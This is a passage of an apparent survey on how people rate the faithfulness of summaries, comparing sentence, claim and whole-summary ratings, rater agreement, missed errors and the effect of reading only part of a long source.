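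However, the gain in agreement may only reflect that the raters accepted nearly everything. With fine ratings, the correctness scores were 0.99 for the physicians' answers, 0.98 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. If these are the shares of answers that raters accepted, then raters who accepted the same shares at random would reach a Randolph's kappa of about 0.87. The observed agreement was barely higher, at 0.88 to 0.90. The study can't show whether fine rating would help raters find the same errors in worse answers.

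The rating method also changed the ranking. When raters judged whole answers, the physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness, below the two models' 0.92 and 0.93. Judged sentence by sentence, the physicians' answers scored 0.99 and came first. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters took length and polish as signs of correctness, since the physicians wrote the shortest answers. Alternatively, raters may have marked the short answers down for omissions. They were supposed to score omissions under other questions, but someone giving an overall score may not keep the questions separate. A rater who sees one highlighted sentence, by contrast, has no obvious way to penalize an omission.

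### Time and sampling in CQA-Eval

Fine ratings took 459.8 seconds per answer, and coarse ones took 239.3. Bologna and colleagues found that rating only three of the six sentences took about as long as a coarse rating. Scores from three sentences correlated above 0.8 with scores from all six, and the raters' correctness scores still varied less than under coarse rating.

That correlation is inflated because the three sentences are also among the six. Even if the ratings of an answer's sentences were unrelated to each other, the average of three would correlate at about 0.71 with the average of all six. The comparison with coarse ratings is more informative because it doesn't compare a sample with an average that includes it.

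Halving the number of units also would not halve the time when evaluators have to read a long source. If reading takes 30 minutes and judging all the clauses takes another 20, judging half of them saves only 10 of the 50 minutes.

The physicians found fine rating more mentally demanding than coarse rating (4.5 against 4.0 out of 7) but less frustrating (1.5 against 2.5). They were about equally confident in both. Each physician also rated six answers a second time at the end of the study. On correctness, their first and second ratings matched 97.2% of the time with coarse rating but only 86.4% with fine rating. Self-agreement was also lower with fine rating on relevance (63.9% against 86.1%), but higher on the communication of risks (66.7% against 47.2%). With so few answers, these differences were not statistically significant.

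### Sentences, clauses, claims and names

Studies that rate one part of a text at a time differ in how small they make the parts. Bologna and colleagues chose sentences instead of clauses because the answers they were evaluating were short. Like Krishna and colleagues, they thought judging single names would cost too much.

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) compared rating by sentence with rating by single claim on the same texts. The study used two summaries of a hospital stay for each of 100 patients, one written by a clinician and one by a language model, and split each summary both ways. Three clinicians checked each sentence and claim against the notes in the patient's record and labeled it as supported, not supported or not addressed. They agreed on 88.5% of claims and 84.7% of sentences in the model's summaries, and on 73.3% of claims and 66.6% of sentences in the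 clinician-written summaries.

These figures are for separate units, so averaging doesn't affect them, but smaller units have another built-in advantage because they give raters fewer claims to disagree about. There were about 2.2 claims per sentence. If the clinicians had disagreed about each claim independently, 88.5% agreement on claims would have meant about 76% on sentences, but they reached 84.7%. The higher figure for claims therefore doesn't mean that splitting sentences made the clinicians better at checking the same content.

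Rating smaller units also did little to improve agreement where there was a possible error. Among the units of the model's summaries that at least one clinician had marked as not supported, agreement was 34.0% for claims and 31.4% for sentences. Selecting these units necessarily lowers agreement for both sizes, since it excludes everything that all three clinicians accepted, but most of the difference between the sizes also disappears.

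The clinicians spent 1,618 hours on the 13,290 units, or nearly two and a half minutes per judgment. Splitting sentences into claims more than doubles the number of judgments, so it costs more overall unless raters judge a claim in less than half the time they need for a sentence.

Claims did have a practical advantage over sentences for human-written text. Clinicians' notes include lists, fragments, instructions and questions, and 19.8% of the "sentences" in their summaries contained nothing a rater could check. When a language model rewrote the same text as claims, the share fell to 0.4%. Sentences in the model's own summaries rarely had this problem.

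### What splitting loses

Splitting a summary into smaller claims has no natural stopping point. *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, a study of news summaries, acknowledges that a practical definition of an atomic fact may be impossible. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". This sentence obviously contains two claims, but one could also extract "At least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban" and "California exists". Each such extra claim adds an easy point to the score. According to the same paper, earlier studies had not found that smaller claims consistently improve fact-checking.

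Raters can misjudge a unit that is too small because it lacks context, or reject one that is too large because of a single wrong detail. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a statement that France had 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding its overseas departments. If the whole statement is one unit, it scores zero when only the year is wrong. If "France has a population of 64.5 million" is a separate unit, a rater may reject a correct number after comparing it with a figure for another year or one that includes the overseas departments.

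They solve this by keeping the statement whole and scoring each part. The population is the main claim, and the year and the exclusion are qualifiers, so a statement with only the year wrong scores 2/3. They designed this method for a program, but human raters could also read the full sentence and mark which part is wrong. Highlighting a clause within the summary, as Krishna and colleagues did, also lets the rater judge one piece in context.

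Some errors are in the connections between units. Two accurate sentences may be in the wrong order, or the word "therefore" may imply a cause that is not in the source. In one dataset that Zhong and Litman analyzed, with summaries of government reports and scientific papers, annotators found errors in 320 sentences. In 35 of them, the link between statements was faulty, and in another 9, a pronoun or similar reference pointed to the wrong thing or to nothing. Together, these make up about one in seven of the sentences with errors. A rater who sees each claim on its own could easily miss such errors, and software that rewrites the summary as separate claims may remove the faulty link or resolve the pronoun before any rater sees it.

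### Combining the units

Once raters have judged the units, someone has to decide how much each one counts. The bridge summary scored 0.6 with equal weights. If the reopening date counts three times as much as any other clause, the same five judgments give a score of 3/7, or 0.43.

Krishna and colleagues gave every clause the same weight but acknowledge that some matter more. In a summary of a medical trial, errors about the patients, the treatment or the outcome are particularly serious. However, they doubt that one set of weights would suit different fields or even different readers. The older Pyramid method, which measures coverage, gives a fact more weight if more human summaries of the same source include it. This requires several human summaries, which are expensive for a long source. Weighting also loses some of the benefit of averaging when the score depends mainly on a few heavy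 units.

Weighting all units equally can also give extra weight to information that appears in more than one unit. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger use the example of a sentence saying that the footballer Ronaldo played for Corinthians, where he won two trophies. Their program may attach the club to each trophy, which counts the club twice and makes four units out of three pieces of information. If only the club is wrong, the score is 2/4, or 2/3 if the repeated unit is counted once.

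Researchers can average the judgments of a summary's parts, or they can fail any summary that contains an error. Zhong and Litman examined how this choice affects tests of automatic faithfulness evaluators. They used four datasets in which people had judged the sentences or clauses of long-document summaries, and converted those judgments into both an average score and a strict pass or fail for each summary. They then ranked 11 evaluators by how well they matched each version.

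On two of the datasets, the two rankings were nearly the same, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.99. On the other two, which include the clause ratings from LongEval, the rankings were unrelated. A program called InfUsE did best of the evaluators on LongEval's strict labels but worst on LongEval's average scores, probably because almost every summary in that dataset contains an error. The strict labels treat a summary with one bad clause the same as a summary with twenty, and the published results imply that only 5 of the 80 model-written summaries passed. An evaluator therefore does well on the strict labels mostly by picking out those five.

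Zhong and Litman conclude that average scores are more informative for long summaries, as long as the dataset isn't too lopsided. They take the human judgments as given, so their study isn't evidence that fine-grained ratings are more reliable. It does show that researchers who collect only a single judgment of the whole summary lose information they may need later, since a strict label can be calculated from fine-grained ratings but not the other way round.

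### Why omissions and relevance resist splitting

All these methods split the summary, so they can only measure what it contains. Deleting the two unsupported clauses from the bridge summary would raise its score from 0.6 to 1, even though readers would no longer learn that the bridge had closed. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger note that such scores are generally higher for shorter texts, which make fewer claims.

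Coverage can be rated one unit at a time, but the units must come from a source other than the summary being tested. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) took them from reference summaries, which are human-written summaries that serve as model answers. The researchers divided each reference into short facts, and crowdworkers checked which of these facts appeared in other summaries of the same news article. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 for single facts and 0.76 for whole summaries, so the good agreement didn't depend on averaging.

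When the same pool of workers instead read the article and scored each summary's coverage from 1 to 5, alpha was only 0.22. These scores seem to have depended little on the article. Across 12 systems, they correlated at 0.93 with scores that workers gave without seeing the article, and at 0.88 with summary length. In a comparison of four models, GPT-3 had the highest coarse score for coverage but included the smallest share of the facts in the references, at 27%.

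The fact lists have their own bias, because they define coverage as whatever one writer chose to include. GPT-3 may have picked other facts that were just as important. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues accept that a reference isn't always a true standard, and found that workers rated the references below the summaries from all four models. A writer summarizing a book or a long report has to leave out nearly everything, so two good references could have little in common. The method still has a big advantage for long sources, because raters compare two short texts and only the person who writes the reference has to read the source.

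Relevance is harder to rate one part at a time, because it depends on the reader's question and on the rest of the summary. The clause about the ring road would help a driver but not an accountant. If the summary mentioned the ring road twice, each sentence would look relevant on its own, although one would be redundant. One physician in *CQA-Eval* called the highlighted sentences tricky because each had to be read in context anyway. Bologna and colleagues recommend coarse ratings for relevance and fine ones for correctness.

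Bologna and colleagues make no such recommendation for the communication of risks, on which agreement was poor with both methods. To judge it, the physicians had to decide which risks an answer should have mentioned. They suggest trying a checklist of risks, which would give raters a fixed set of items to look for, like the list of facts from a reference summary.

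## Errors that agreeing raters miss

Raters usually agree more about faithfulness when they judge a summary sentence by sentence, but they may still overlook the same errors. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) compared the errors people found when they checked the same summaries by three methods. The method with by far the highest agreement found the fewest errors.

### Three checks of the same summaries

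The sources were 32 stories, averaging 767 words, that amateur writers had posted on Reddit. GPT and Claude models wrote three summaries of each story, 96 in all. Each story takes only a few minutes to read, so a rater who missed an error had probably read the relevant passage. The experiment therefore tests judgment and attention, but it doesn't measure how many more errors people miss when the source is too long to read properly.

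Raters had to reject a summary if it misrepresented the story or added unsupported details, but they ignored general commentary about the story's themes. They worked in three ways:

- **Sentence by sentence.** Three freelancers from the hiring platform Upwork judged every sentence and explained each rejection. A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them rejected the same sentence. Fleiss' kappa for the sentences was 0.85.
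- **Experts.** Three of the researchers judged each summary as a whole, then discussed their disagreements until they had a common verdict. Before the discussion, all three had agreed on only 46% of the summaries (coin flips would give 25%).
- **AI suggestions.** GPT-4 listed possible errors in each summary. Three other freelancers read the list, wrote why they agreed or disagreed with each item, and then judged the whole summary. The prompt told GPT-4 that it had to find a possible error, so even a perfect summary came with objections.

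Subbiah and colleagues then merged the results. They accepted every rejection by the sentence raters or the experts, but reviewed those from the AI-suggestion group and discarded the ones they considered mistaken. The sentence raters alone had judged 63.5% of the 96 summaries faithful. After the merger, 37.5% (36 summaries) counted as faithful. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

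| Method | Summaries called faithful | Found, of 60 unfaithful summaries | Found by this method alone | Faithful summaries rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence by sentence | 63.5% | 35 | 2 | 0 |
| Experts | 55% | 43 | 4 | 0 |
| AI suggestions | 32% | 50 | 6 | 15 |

Two groups have zeros in the last column because nobody reviewed their rejections. The experts decided which of the AI-suggestion group's rejections to keep, so the merged labels partly reflect the experts' standards. Merging can only make the labels stricter, because each new method can add to the summaries labeled unfaithful but never remove any.

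Many of the missed errors are obvious once someone points them out. In one story, a man invites a woman to dinner on Valentine's Day, kills her and eats her heart, as he does every year. A summary described him as dreaming of finding love, and the sentence raters missed the error. In another story, a man turns down a woman's advances and his husband then insults her. The summary said one man did both, an error only the AI-suggestion group caught. Errors that every method found tended to concern the main events, while the others often involved small details or slight changes of meaning.

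### How a kappa of 0.85 can hide so much

The sentence raters missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries. If each of these had one bad sentence, the raters were wrong about only 25 of more than 500 sentences, or roughly 5%, but under the strict rule that was enough to let through 42% of the unfaithful summaries. Kappa didn't reveal the problem because raters who all accept the same bad sentence agree with one another.

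The voting rule also discarded any objection from a single rater, even a correct one. Of the 35 summaries that the sentence raters rejected, 14 had a sentence that all three rejected, and the other 21 were rejected on two-to-one votes. We would expect this split if each rater had a two-in-three chance of noticing any given error. A majority vote of three such raters would miss about a quarter of the errors (7 in 27). The raters actually missed a larger share, so some errors must have been much harder to notice than others.

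There may be more errors that none of the methods found. We can estimate the total from the overlap between two groups of raters, as ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches. The sentence raters found 35 unfaithful summaries, the experts found 43, and 24 were on both lists. If the two groups missed summaries independently, the total would be about 35 × 43 / 24, or 63. This estimate is probably too low, since both groups are likely to find the obvious errors, which increases the overlap.

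Better summarizers may make this problem worse. The sentence raters found 15 summaries by the three older models unfaithful, and in 9 of these they unanimously rejected at least one sentence. For the three newer models, they did so in 5 of 20. The numbers are small, but it makes sense that the errors in fluent summaries with fewer glaring mistakes would mostly be easy to miss.

### False errors from AI suggestions

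The AI-suggestion group found the most real errors, but it also rejected 15 of the 36 faithful summaries. In one story, Margaret Scott curses the father of the narrator, Hope, using Hope as the vessel. The summary called Hope a victim of the curse. GPT-4 flagged this as an error and the raters agreed, presumably because the curse was aimed at her father. But Hope suffers under it too, and complains that Scott "cursed me to this life".

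The count of 15 may understate how often the suggestions misled people, because a rater who rejected an unfaithful summary for a bad reason still counts in the table as having identified it.

Subbiah and colleagues also tried two other kinds of AI help on a subset of 33 summaries. In one, raters read Claude's critique of the summary. In the other, they read a single possible error suggested by GPT-4, with arguments on both sides. Of these summaries, 25 were unfaithful and 8 faithful according to the merged labels.

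| What the raters did | Found, of 25 unfaithful | Rejected, of 8 faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the whole summary without help | 12 | 0 |
| Judged each sentence without help | 15 | 0 |
| Read Claude's critique | 9 | 3 |
| Read one possible error, argued both ways | 16 | 3 |
| Read several possible errors | 21 | 1 |
| Discussed their verdicts (experts) | 18 | 0 |

The comparison favors the sentence ratings, the experts and the lists of several possible errors, because their results went into the merged labels. If another group found a real error that these three had missed, it would count as a false alarm. But this can't explain why raters with Claude's critique found fewer of the known errors than raters with no help. In the one critique that the paper prints, Claude correctly notes that a character agrees to go to rehab later than the summary claims, then calls the inconsistency minor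 and concludes that the summary is otherwise consistent. A rater who trusted that conclusion could easily accept the summary.

### Where the raters come from

Before choosing Upwork, Subbiah and colleagues compared it with Amazon Mechanical Turk. Four people from each platform judged whole summaries, and a summary passed if at least three accepted it. The Turk workers passed 97% of the summaries, the Upwork freelancers 64%, and the researchers 45%. These percentages match the subset of 33 summaries, which explains why the researchers' figure is lower than their 55% for all 96. If the Turk workers judged the same subset, they rejected one of the 33 summaries, although 25 contained errors.

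This test covered one group of Turk workers under one set of conditions, and another group might do better. However, Krishna and colleagues found a similar gap in their screening test, where Turk workers were right 62% of the time and Upwork freelancers 90%. The Turk workers had a kappa of only 0.15, compared with 0.71 for the freelancers, although all the Turk workers held the platform's "Master's" qualification and had approval ratings above 90%. The researchers had interviewed nine freelancers and hired the six who scored at least 85%.

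In this test, higher agreement did go with higher accuracy. When half the items contain errors, as they did here, and raters with accuracy *a* make their mistakes independently and in both directions equally often, the expected kappa is

(2a − 1)²

which gives 0.06 for an accuracy of 62% and 0.64 for 90%. Both observed kappas were somewhat higher, probably because raters tended to be fooled by the same clauses. The formula no longer works when everyone overlooks the same errors, as often happened with the Reddit stories.

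Careless raters can also err in the other direction. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, spent almost £800 on 124 crowdworkers from the platform Prolific, who marked errors in one-line summaries of hotel descriptions. The researchers took the usual precautions of running three pilot studies, admitting only native English speakers with approval ratings above 90%, and paying a bonus to workers who passed two attention checks. Only 24% of the workers passed the checks, one of which described a hotel in Dubai as having views across the Hudson River.

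Unlike the Turk workers, the workers in Schmidtová and colleagues' study marked too many errors. When experts at the hotel search company trivago reviewed 60 of the marked passages, they found no error in 32. The problem was worse for longer descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a piece of information assumed it was missing, despite instructions to use the browser's search function. Workers who give up on searching a hotel description are unlikely to search a 50-page report.

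Raters in one study can both miss real errors and mark false ones, and these mistakes partly cancel out in the average faithfulness score. If they miss ten real errors and mark ten false ones, the average will be right even though the list of errors has twenty mistakes. A plausible average is therefore poor evidence that the raters identified errors correctly.

### Summaries that are mostly right

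A rater may also notice an error and accept the summary anyway. Suppose the source supports two of a summary's three sentences, so the sentences score 1, 1 and 0. Under the strict rule, the summary's label is its lowest sentence score, which is 0. But the average is 0.67, and a rater who asks whether the summary is generally right will call it faithful. Zhang and colleagues call this tendency averaging bias.

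The test compares human labels for whole summaries with the lowest and average sentence scores from five language models. Suppose every summary has three sentences, each with a 90% chance of being faithful. If people apply the strict rule and the model judges every sentence correctly, the lowest score matches the human label perfectly. The average still has a correlation of 0.95 with the human label, because summaries without errors have the highest averages. If the average matches the human labels at least as well as the lowest score does, people probably weren't applying the strict rule.

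If a model wrongly flags one sentence in a ten-sentence summary, the lowest score changes from 1 to 0, but the average falls by only 0.1. An unreliable model could therefore make the average look better even if people were perfectly strict. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many mistakes the test can tolerate in each dataset, assuming that errors occur independently in different sentences. For the summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the limit was 17.5% of sentences. One of the researchers labeled 25 summaries from each dataset by hand, and all the models' error rates were below the limits.

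Both datasets in which the average did better for all five models have problems. In AggreFact-Other, 33 of the 61 sentences in the hand-labeled sample were fragments or otherwise impossible to judge, leaving only 28 for checking the models. In HaluEval, Zhang and colleagues treat the labels as human, but Ding and colleagues list ChatGPT as the annotator. If Ding and colleagues are right, the HaluEval result is weak evidence of how people rate summaries.

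The evidence is also weaker for longer summaries. DiverSumm has the longest in the study, with a mean length of 8.5 sentences. The average did better there for three models, and the strict rule did better for two. All five models flagged the same sentence in only 7% of the summaries that people had called faithful. The hand check confirmed 5 of 10 such flags, and 3 of the others were unclear. On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, where results for the two rules also split three to two, the hand check confirmed 10 of 13.

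The bias can be present even when the result is weak. In a simulation based on DiverSumm, the two correlations were equal even when 40% of the labels came from a lenient rule that accepted any summary in which at least half the sentences were faithful.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern within sentences. They took two datasets in which people had labeled each sentence and used a language model to split each sentence into about five claims. For every model they tested, averaging the claim scores matched the human labels better than the strict rule did. A sentence with one wrong detail may pass for the same reason as a summary with one wrong sentence. However, when the researchers checked 20 sentences that people had accepted and all five models had flagged, they found a real error in only 9. With so many false alarms, the strict rule would do badly even against perfect human labels.

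Missed errors could also explain these results. A rater who tries to be strict but notices each bad sentence only half the time will reject 50% of summaries with one bad sentence, 75% of those with two and 94% of those with four. Her labels will follow the number of errors, much as if she were averaging, although she never knowingly forgives one. Telling her to be stricter wouldn't help, but asking for a separate verdict on each sentence might. The test by Zhang and colleagues can't distinguish her from a rater who sees the errors and doesn't mind them.

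### When there is no single right answer

Some apparent mistakes are reasonable differences of interpretation. One of the Reddit stories is told from the viewpoint of a terrier who believes his name is Tomorrow, because a girl said "I'll see you tomorrow" with such feeling. The summary introduces "a small terrier named Tomorrow", which Subbiah and colleagues count as an error because readers can infer that it isn't really his name. A rater who accepted the dog's point of view wouldn't obviously be wrong. The researchers removed stories that were too ambiguous for them to agree on, but cases like this one remained.

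Ding and colleagues tried to separate such cases from real errors. Two graduate students labeled 2,044 sentences from 412 model-written summaries, using these categories:

| Label | Meaning | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | The source has an equivalent for everything in the sentence | 61% |
| Implicitly supported | The sentence follows from the source, but the source doesn't spell it out | 13% |
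| Out-dependent | The sentence follows only with outside knowledge | 9% |
| Ambiguous | Different readings of the text lead to different labels | Under 1% |
| Fabricated or contradicting | Neither the source nor outside knowledge supports the sentence, or the source contradicts it | About 15% |

The remaining sentences contained no facts to check.

For an out-dependent sentence, such as the one about the golfer's green jacket, the annotator had to cite a reliable web page that supplied the missing knowledge. For an ambiguous sentence, the annotator recorded the label each reading would receive. In one summary, a chemical plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The protests took place in 2007, but the article doesn't give a date for the relocation. The sentence is supported if "in 2007" refers to the protests and fabricated if it refers to the relocation.

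In these data, rules about outside knowledge matter far more than ambiguous wording. Counting out-dependent sentences as faithful raises the share of faithful sentences from 74% to 83%. The sources were mostly factual, however. Truly ambiguous sentences are probably more common in fiction than the 1% found here, because much of fiction's meaning is implied.

Disagreement between raters is a poor guide to which sentences are ambiguous. The source documents came from FaithBench, an earlier dataset whose annotators could label a statement "questionable" if people might reasonably disagree about it. Ding and colleagues reexamined some of those labels. One summary said that the golfer Camilo Villegas tied a record by scoring two holes-in-one. Two of the four annotators called this questionable and one called it harmless. But the record in the article was for the players' combined total of five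 holes-in-one that day, so the sentence is wrong.

In the opposite case, all the annotators marked a sentence as an error, but Ding and colleagues consider it ambiguous. The article was about a Russian jet that Turkey had shot down. It said that, according to Turkey, the jet had ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and the summary took this to mean Syrian airspace. Ding and colleagues point out that "its" could refer to more than one country. Most readers would probably side with the original annotators, since Turkey would be unlikely to warn a jet to leave Syria. People can also disagree about what counts as ambiguous.

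Careful procedures reduce plain mistakes but don't eliminate them. Ding and colleagues trained and tested their annotators, gave them software that highlighted likely evidence, had a second person review every label, and used five language models to look for remaining errors. Another reader still corrected dozens of labels.

### Missing accuracy figures for long novels

To measure how many errors people miss in summaries of long documents, researchers need long documents, summaries with known errors, and raters who don't know where the errors are. *LongNovel* has the first two, with a test set of 600 summaries, half of them with errors, of texts from about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. But its human result is an agreement of 0.902 between two annotators on 204 summaries, which doesn't measure how many errors they found.

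The annotators were two researchers in language processing, and their task was easier than ordinary rating. They had no strict time limit and saw an unfaithful summary beside a faithful version, so they only had to check the novel for the points where the two differed. Someone with a single summary has to consider every sentence. The high agreement is good evidence that the errors are real, but weak evidence of how many an ordinary rater would find.

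Agreement also varied with the type of error. Cohen's kappa was 1.00 for invented events and for wrong numbers, relationships and causes, but 0.82 for events in the wrong order. Language models had trouble with the order of events too. GPT-5.2 identified 83% of the wrong numbers but only 36% of the ordering errors. Checking a number usually requires finding one passage in the source, whereas checking the order of events requires finding at least two and remembering which came first.

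*LongNovel* reports each model's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful summaries it accepts and the share of unfaithful ones it rejects. A model that accepts every summary scores 50%. On the longest texts, DeepSeek-v4-flash scored 83% and GPT-5.2 scored 74%. Without a comparable figure for people, we can't tell whether a human rater would have done better. Other models also labeled 232 of the 600 test summaries before any human revision. GPT-4.1 and Claude gave initial ratings, and Gemini made the decision.

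### Testing automatic judges on flawed labels

An automatic judge can score lower for finding errors that people missed. Subbiah and colleagues show this by scoring the same judges twice, first against the sentence raters' labels and then against the merged labels.

The best judge used the method of Kim and colleagues, in which one model splits the summary into claims and GPT-4 checks each claim. Its balanced accuracy was 67.1% against the sentence raters' labels and 65.3% against the merged labels. The human experts scored 68.7% and 85.8%. The sentence raters' labels understate the experts' lead because they count the experts as wrong on 19 summaries in which the experts had found errors that the sentence raters missed. But the merged labels include the experts' own rejections, so they exaggerate the lead.

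The share of GPT-4's approved summaries that were faithful changed more than the judge's overall score. It was 78% by the sentence raters' labels but only 51% by the merged labels. Anyone who relied on the first figure to decide which summaries to publish would publish more than twice as many unfaithful ones as expected.

However, the judges' ranking hardly changed. Of the eight scored on all 96 summaries, only two adjacent judges swapped places. Flawed labels may therefore be good enough for choosing between judges that differ widely, even when they make the judges look better or worse than they are.

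This may not hold for very good judges. A judge that matched the merged labels exactly would reject all 35 summaries that the sentence raters had rejected, but also 25 of the 61 that they had accepted. If it were tested against the sentence raters' labels, its correct objections to those 25 summaries would count as false alarms. Its balanced accuracy would be about 80%, compared with 100% for a judge that repeated every oversight of the sentence raters.

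## How reading all, part or none of the source changes ratings

A novel or a 50-page report is often too long for raters to read in full just to rate one summary. They may instead read part of it, search it for names and numbers, rely on memory, or judge the summary by itself. How this affects their ratings depends on what they are judging, because some judgments require only one passage of the source and others require all of it.

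### Why unsupported claims take longer to settle

In the bridge example, a rater could confirm that the reopening date was missing only by searching the whole report. False claims that no passage mentions are slow to check, but raters can quickly reject one that a passage contradicts. A rater who finds the closure date, 9 March, can reject the claim about May as quickly as one who finds the £4 million estimate can accept the cost. Krishna and colleagues report that their raters had to search the source thoroughly before they could confidently mark a clause as incorrect.

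Many false claims lack a passage that plainly refutes them. Kim and colleagues analyzed 205 claims that readers of the books had rejected. The books directly contradicted only 37% of them, such as a claim that a character had a "brief affair" with a man she was married to. Rejecting another 50% required indirect reasoning. One of these claims was that a dead author's mother confronts the woman who sold her daughter's manuscript. The rater rejected it because the confrontation never happens, which no single quotation can show. Raters cited no evidence for a rejection only when they had found nothing in the book relevant to the claim.

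Omissions are even harder to notice after a partial reading. Wu and colleagues mention mystery novels, in which the importance of an early detail may become clear only near the end. A rater who stops halfway can't tell that the summary should have included that detail.

A single passage can also mislead. In one scene of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The rest of the chapter makes this clear, but Wu and colleagues' model was given only a short passage and summarized the scene as a marriage proposal. A rater with the same passage might well have accepted this summary. Confirming a claim from one passage is usually quick, but it is reliable only if nothing elsewhere in the source changes what the passage means.

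### What half a reading does to a score

Suppose a summary makes 20 claims, of which 16 are true and 4 are false. Each claim can be checked against only one passage, and these passages are spread randomly through the source. A rater who reads half the source and makes no mistakes will, on average, confirm 8 of the true claims and refute 2 of the false ones. The score then depends on how the 10 unresolved claims are counted.

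| | Unresolved claims count as unfaithful | Unresolved claims count as faithful | Rater drops unresolved claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source contradicts the 4 false claims | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| The source never mentions the 4 false claims | 40% | 100% | 100% |

The correct score is 80% in both rows. The rule for unresolved claims changes the result by up to 60 points, far more than most differences between raters.

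More generally, let p be the share of claims that are true and f the share of the source that the rater reads. If the source contradicts every false claim, the three rules give

- fp if unresolved claims count as unfaithful,
- 1 − f(1 − p) if they count as faithful, and
- p if the rater drops them.

Reading more brings the first two scores closer to the correct one. At 90% of the source, they are 72% and 82%.

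Dropping unresolved claims from the score works only if true and false claims are equally easy to settle. If 80% of a summary's claims are true and the rest are invented, the rater never finds a passage that refutes the invented ones, so the score stays at 100% even after the rater has read nine tenths of the source. Only after reading all of it can the rater count every claim without evidence as false, which gives the correct score of 80%.

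Claims that depend on two passages, such as those about the order of events, cause a similar problem. Someone who reads half the source will see both passages only about a quarter of the time. If the 4 false claims are of this kind and the true ones need only one passage, the rater confirms 8 claims and refutes 1. Dropping the claims the rater couldn't check gives a score of 8/9, or 89%.

Partial reading can also favor one system over another. Suppose two summarizers are both right 80% of the time, but one takes 15 of its 20 claims from the first half of the source and the other takes only 5. A rater who reads only the first half and counts unresolved claims as unfaithful will give the first system 60% (12 of 20) and the second 20% (4 of 20). Real systems also differ in which parts of the source they emphasize. Wu and colleagues' raters noticed that the model tended to focus on earlier parts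 of the books. Kim and colleagues' raters complained that at least 20% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries overemphasized the ending, compared with 7.7% for GPT-4 Turbo.

### Raters who read the whole book

Wu and colleagues trained their model on ratings of short steps but tested it with people who had read the books. They chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, 34 of them fiction. Two people read each book, and each wrote a summary. They then rated the model-written summaries and each other's from 1 to 7 for overall quality. They also scored accuracy, coverage, coherence and abstraction (whether a summary described larger themes or just listed events).

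Reading a book took over 12 hours on average, and writing the summary took over an hour more. The two readers agreed on the relative quality of model-written summaries nearly 80% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers agreed on 73% of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Raters can therefore agree often even when the source is very long, at least if they read all of it. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because agreement is easier when one summary is clearly better. The book summaries came from models of two sizes and several kinds of training, so many of the differences in quality may have been large.

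Writing a summary first probably helped the raters notice omissions, since they had already decided what was important. It may also have biased them towards summaries that resembled their own. More than 15% of the best model's summaries received a 5 and more than 5% received a 6, but most had serious problems. The raters most often complained that the model confused characters and attributed actions to the wrong person. They also found many summaries missed the essence of the story. One summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. A rater could have noticed that without reading the book, but would need to read a new novel to notice most omissions from its summary.

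Raters of shorter sources have also said they needed to read everything. Krishna and colleagues asked five of the raters who had worked with highlighted passages whether the highlights would have been enough. Three said no, and two said they sometimes would have been for the SQuALITY stories. One rater started by skimming but found it easier to read the entire document first. Others explained that a highlighted passage might not name the character it was about, or might describe earlier work by other researchers rather than the biomedical article's own.

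These are the opinions of five people, who could not know which errors they would have missed with the highlights alone. But their reasons are specific and suggest that raters who see only excerpts will make mistakes even about claims that the excerpts seem to settle. Krishna and colleagues recommend telling raters to read the whole source.

### Raters who already know the book

Kim and colleagues' raters had read the books for pleasure before the study, so they could rely largely on memory. Most of the books had come out in 2023 or early 2024, so the raters had probably read them fairly recently. The instructions said they should have read the entire book closely but shouldn't need to reread it for most claims. Raters could scroll through the text and search it for keywords. For each claim, they chose a label, explained their choice and, where possible, quoted evidence.

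The raters found broad claims easy to judge but hard to cite evidence for. One could tell immediately whether a claim such as "The book grapples with the scars of colonialism" was true, but had trouble finding a quotation that proved it. Another could have cited 20 or 30 passages for a single general statement. A third thought the only accurate citation for a claim about writing style would be the whole book.

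Someone who hasn't read the book can quickly check a name, place or date with a keyword search, but has no keyword to check a claim that the story is told out of order. One summary described a book as non-linear and full of flashbacks, and a reader of the book rejected this because the story is largely linear.

Kim and colleagues also let raters, who knew the whole source, answer "can't verify". Raters gave this answer for 0.35% of claims by Claude 3 Opus, the lowest share, and 4.1% of claims by GPT-3.5 Turbo, the highest. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score is 71.5% if these unresolved claims count as unfaithful and 75.7% if they count as faithful. The choice changes the score by only 4 points here, compared with 50 or 60 in the example of the half-read source. The label "partial support" matters more, because raters applied it to between 7% and 17% of claims.

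Because the raters had read the whole book, they could also comment on what was missing. They mentioned omissions in 52% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and 85% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Depending on the model, between a third and two thirds of the summaries lacked key events. These figures are probably too low, because the raters wrote free-form comments and didn't list every omission. They also criticized the order of events in at least a third of each model's summaries.

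Memory is less reliable than a fresh reading, and a rater who confidently misremembers a detail has no reason to look it up. The study can't show how often this happened, because it had no comparison group that read the books just before rating.

### Judging one step at a time

The people who rated summaries for Wu and colleagues' training data read only a small part of each book, or none of it. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens, and the model usually needed four rounds to reduce these to a single summary. At every round, raters compared the new summary with the text the model had just summarized. In later rounds, this text consisted only of other summaries, and the raters did not go back to the book.

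Readers of the complete books rated the final summaries significantly lower than raters had rated any single step. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from one round to the next. If each round introduces errors into 10% of the claims and never corrects earlier ones, raters who check one round at a time will always find 90% of the claims faithful. But after four rounds, only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the claims will still match the book.

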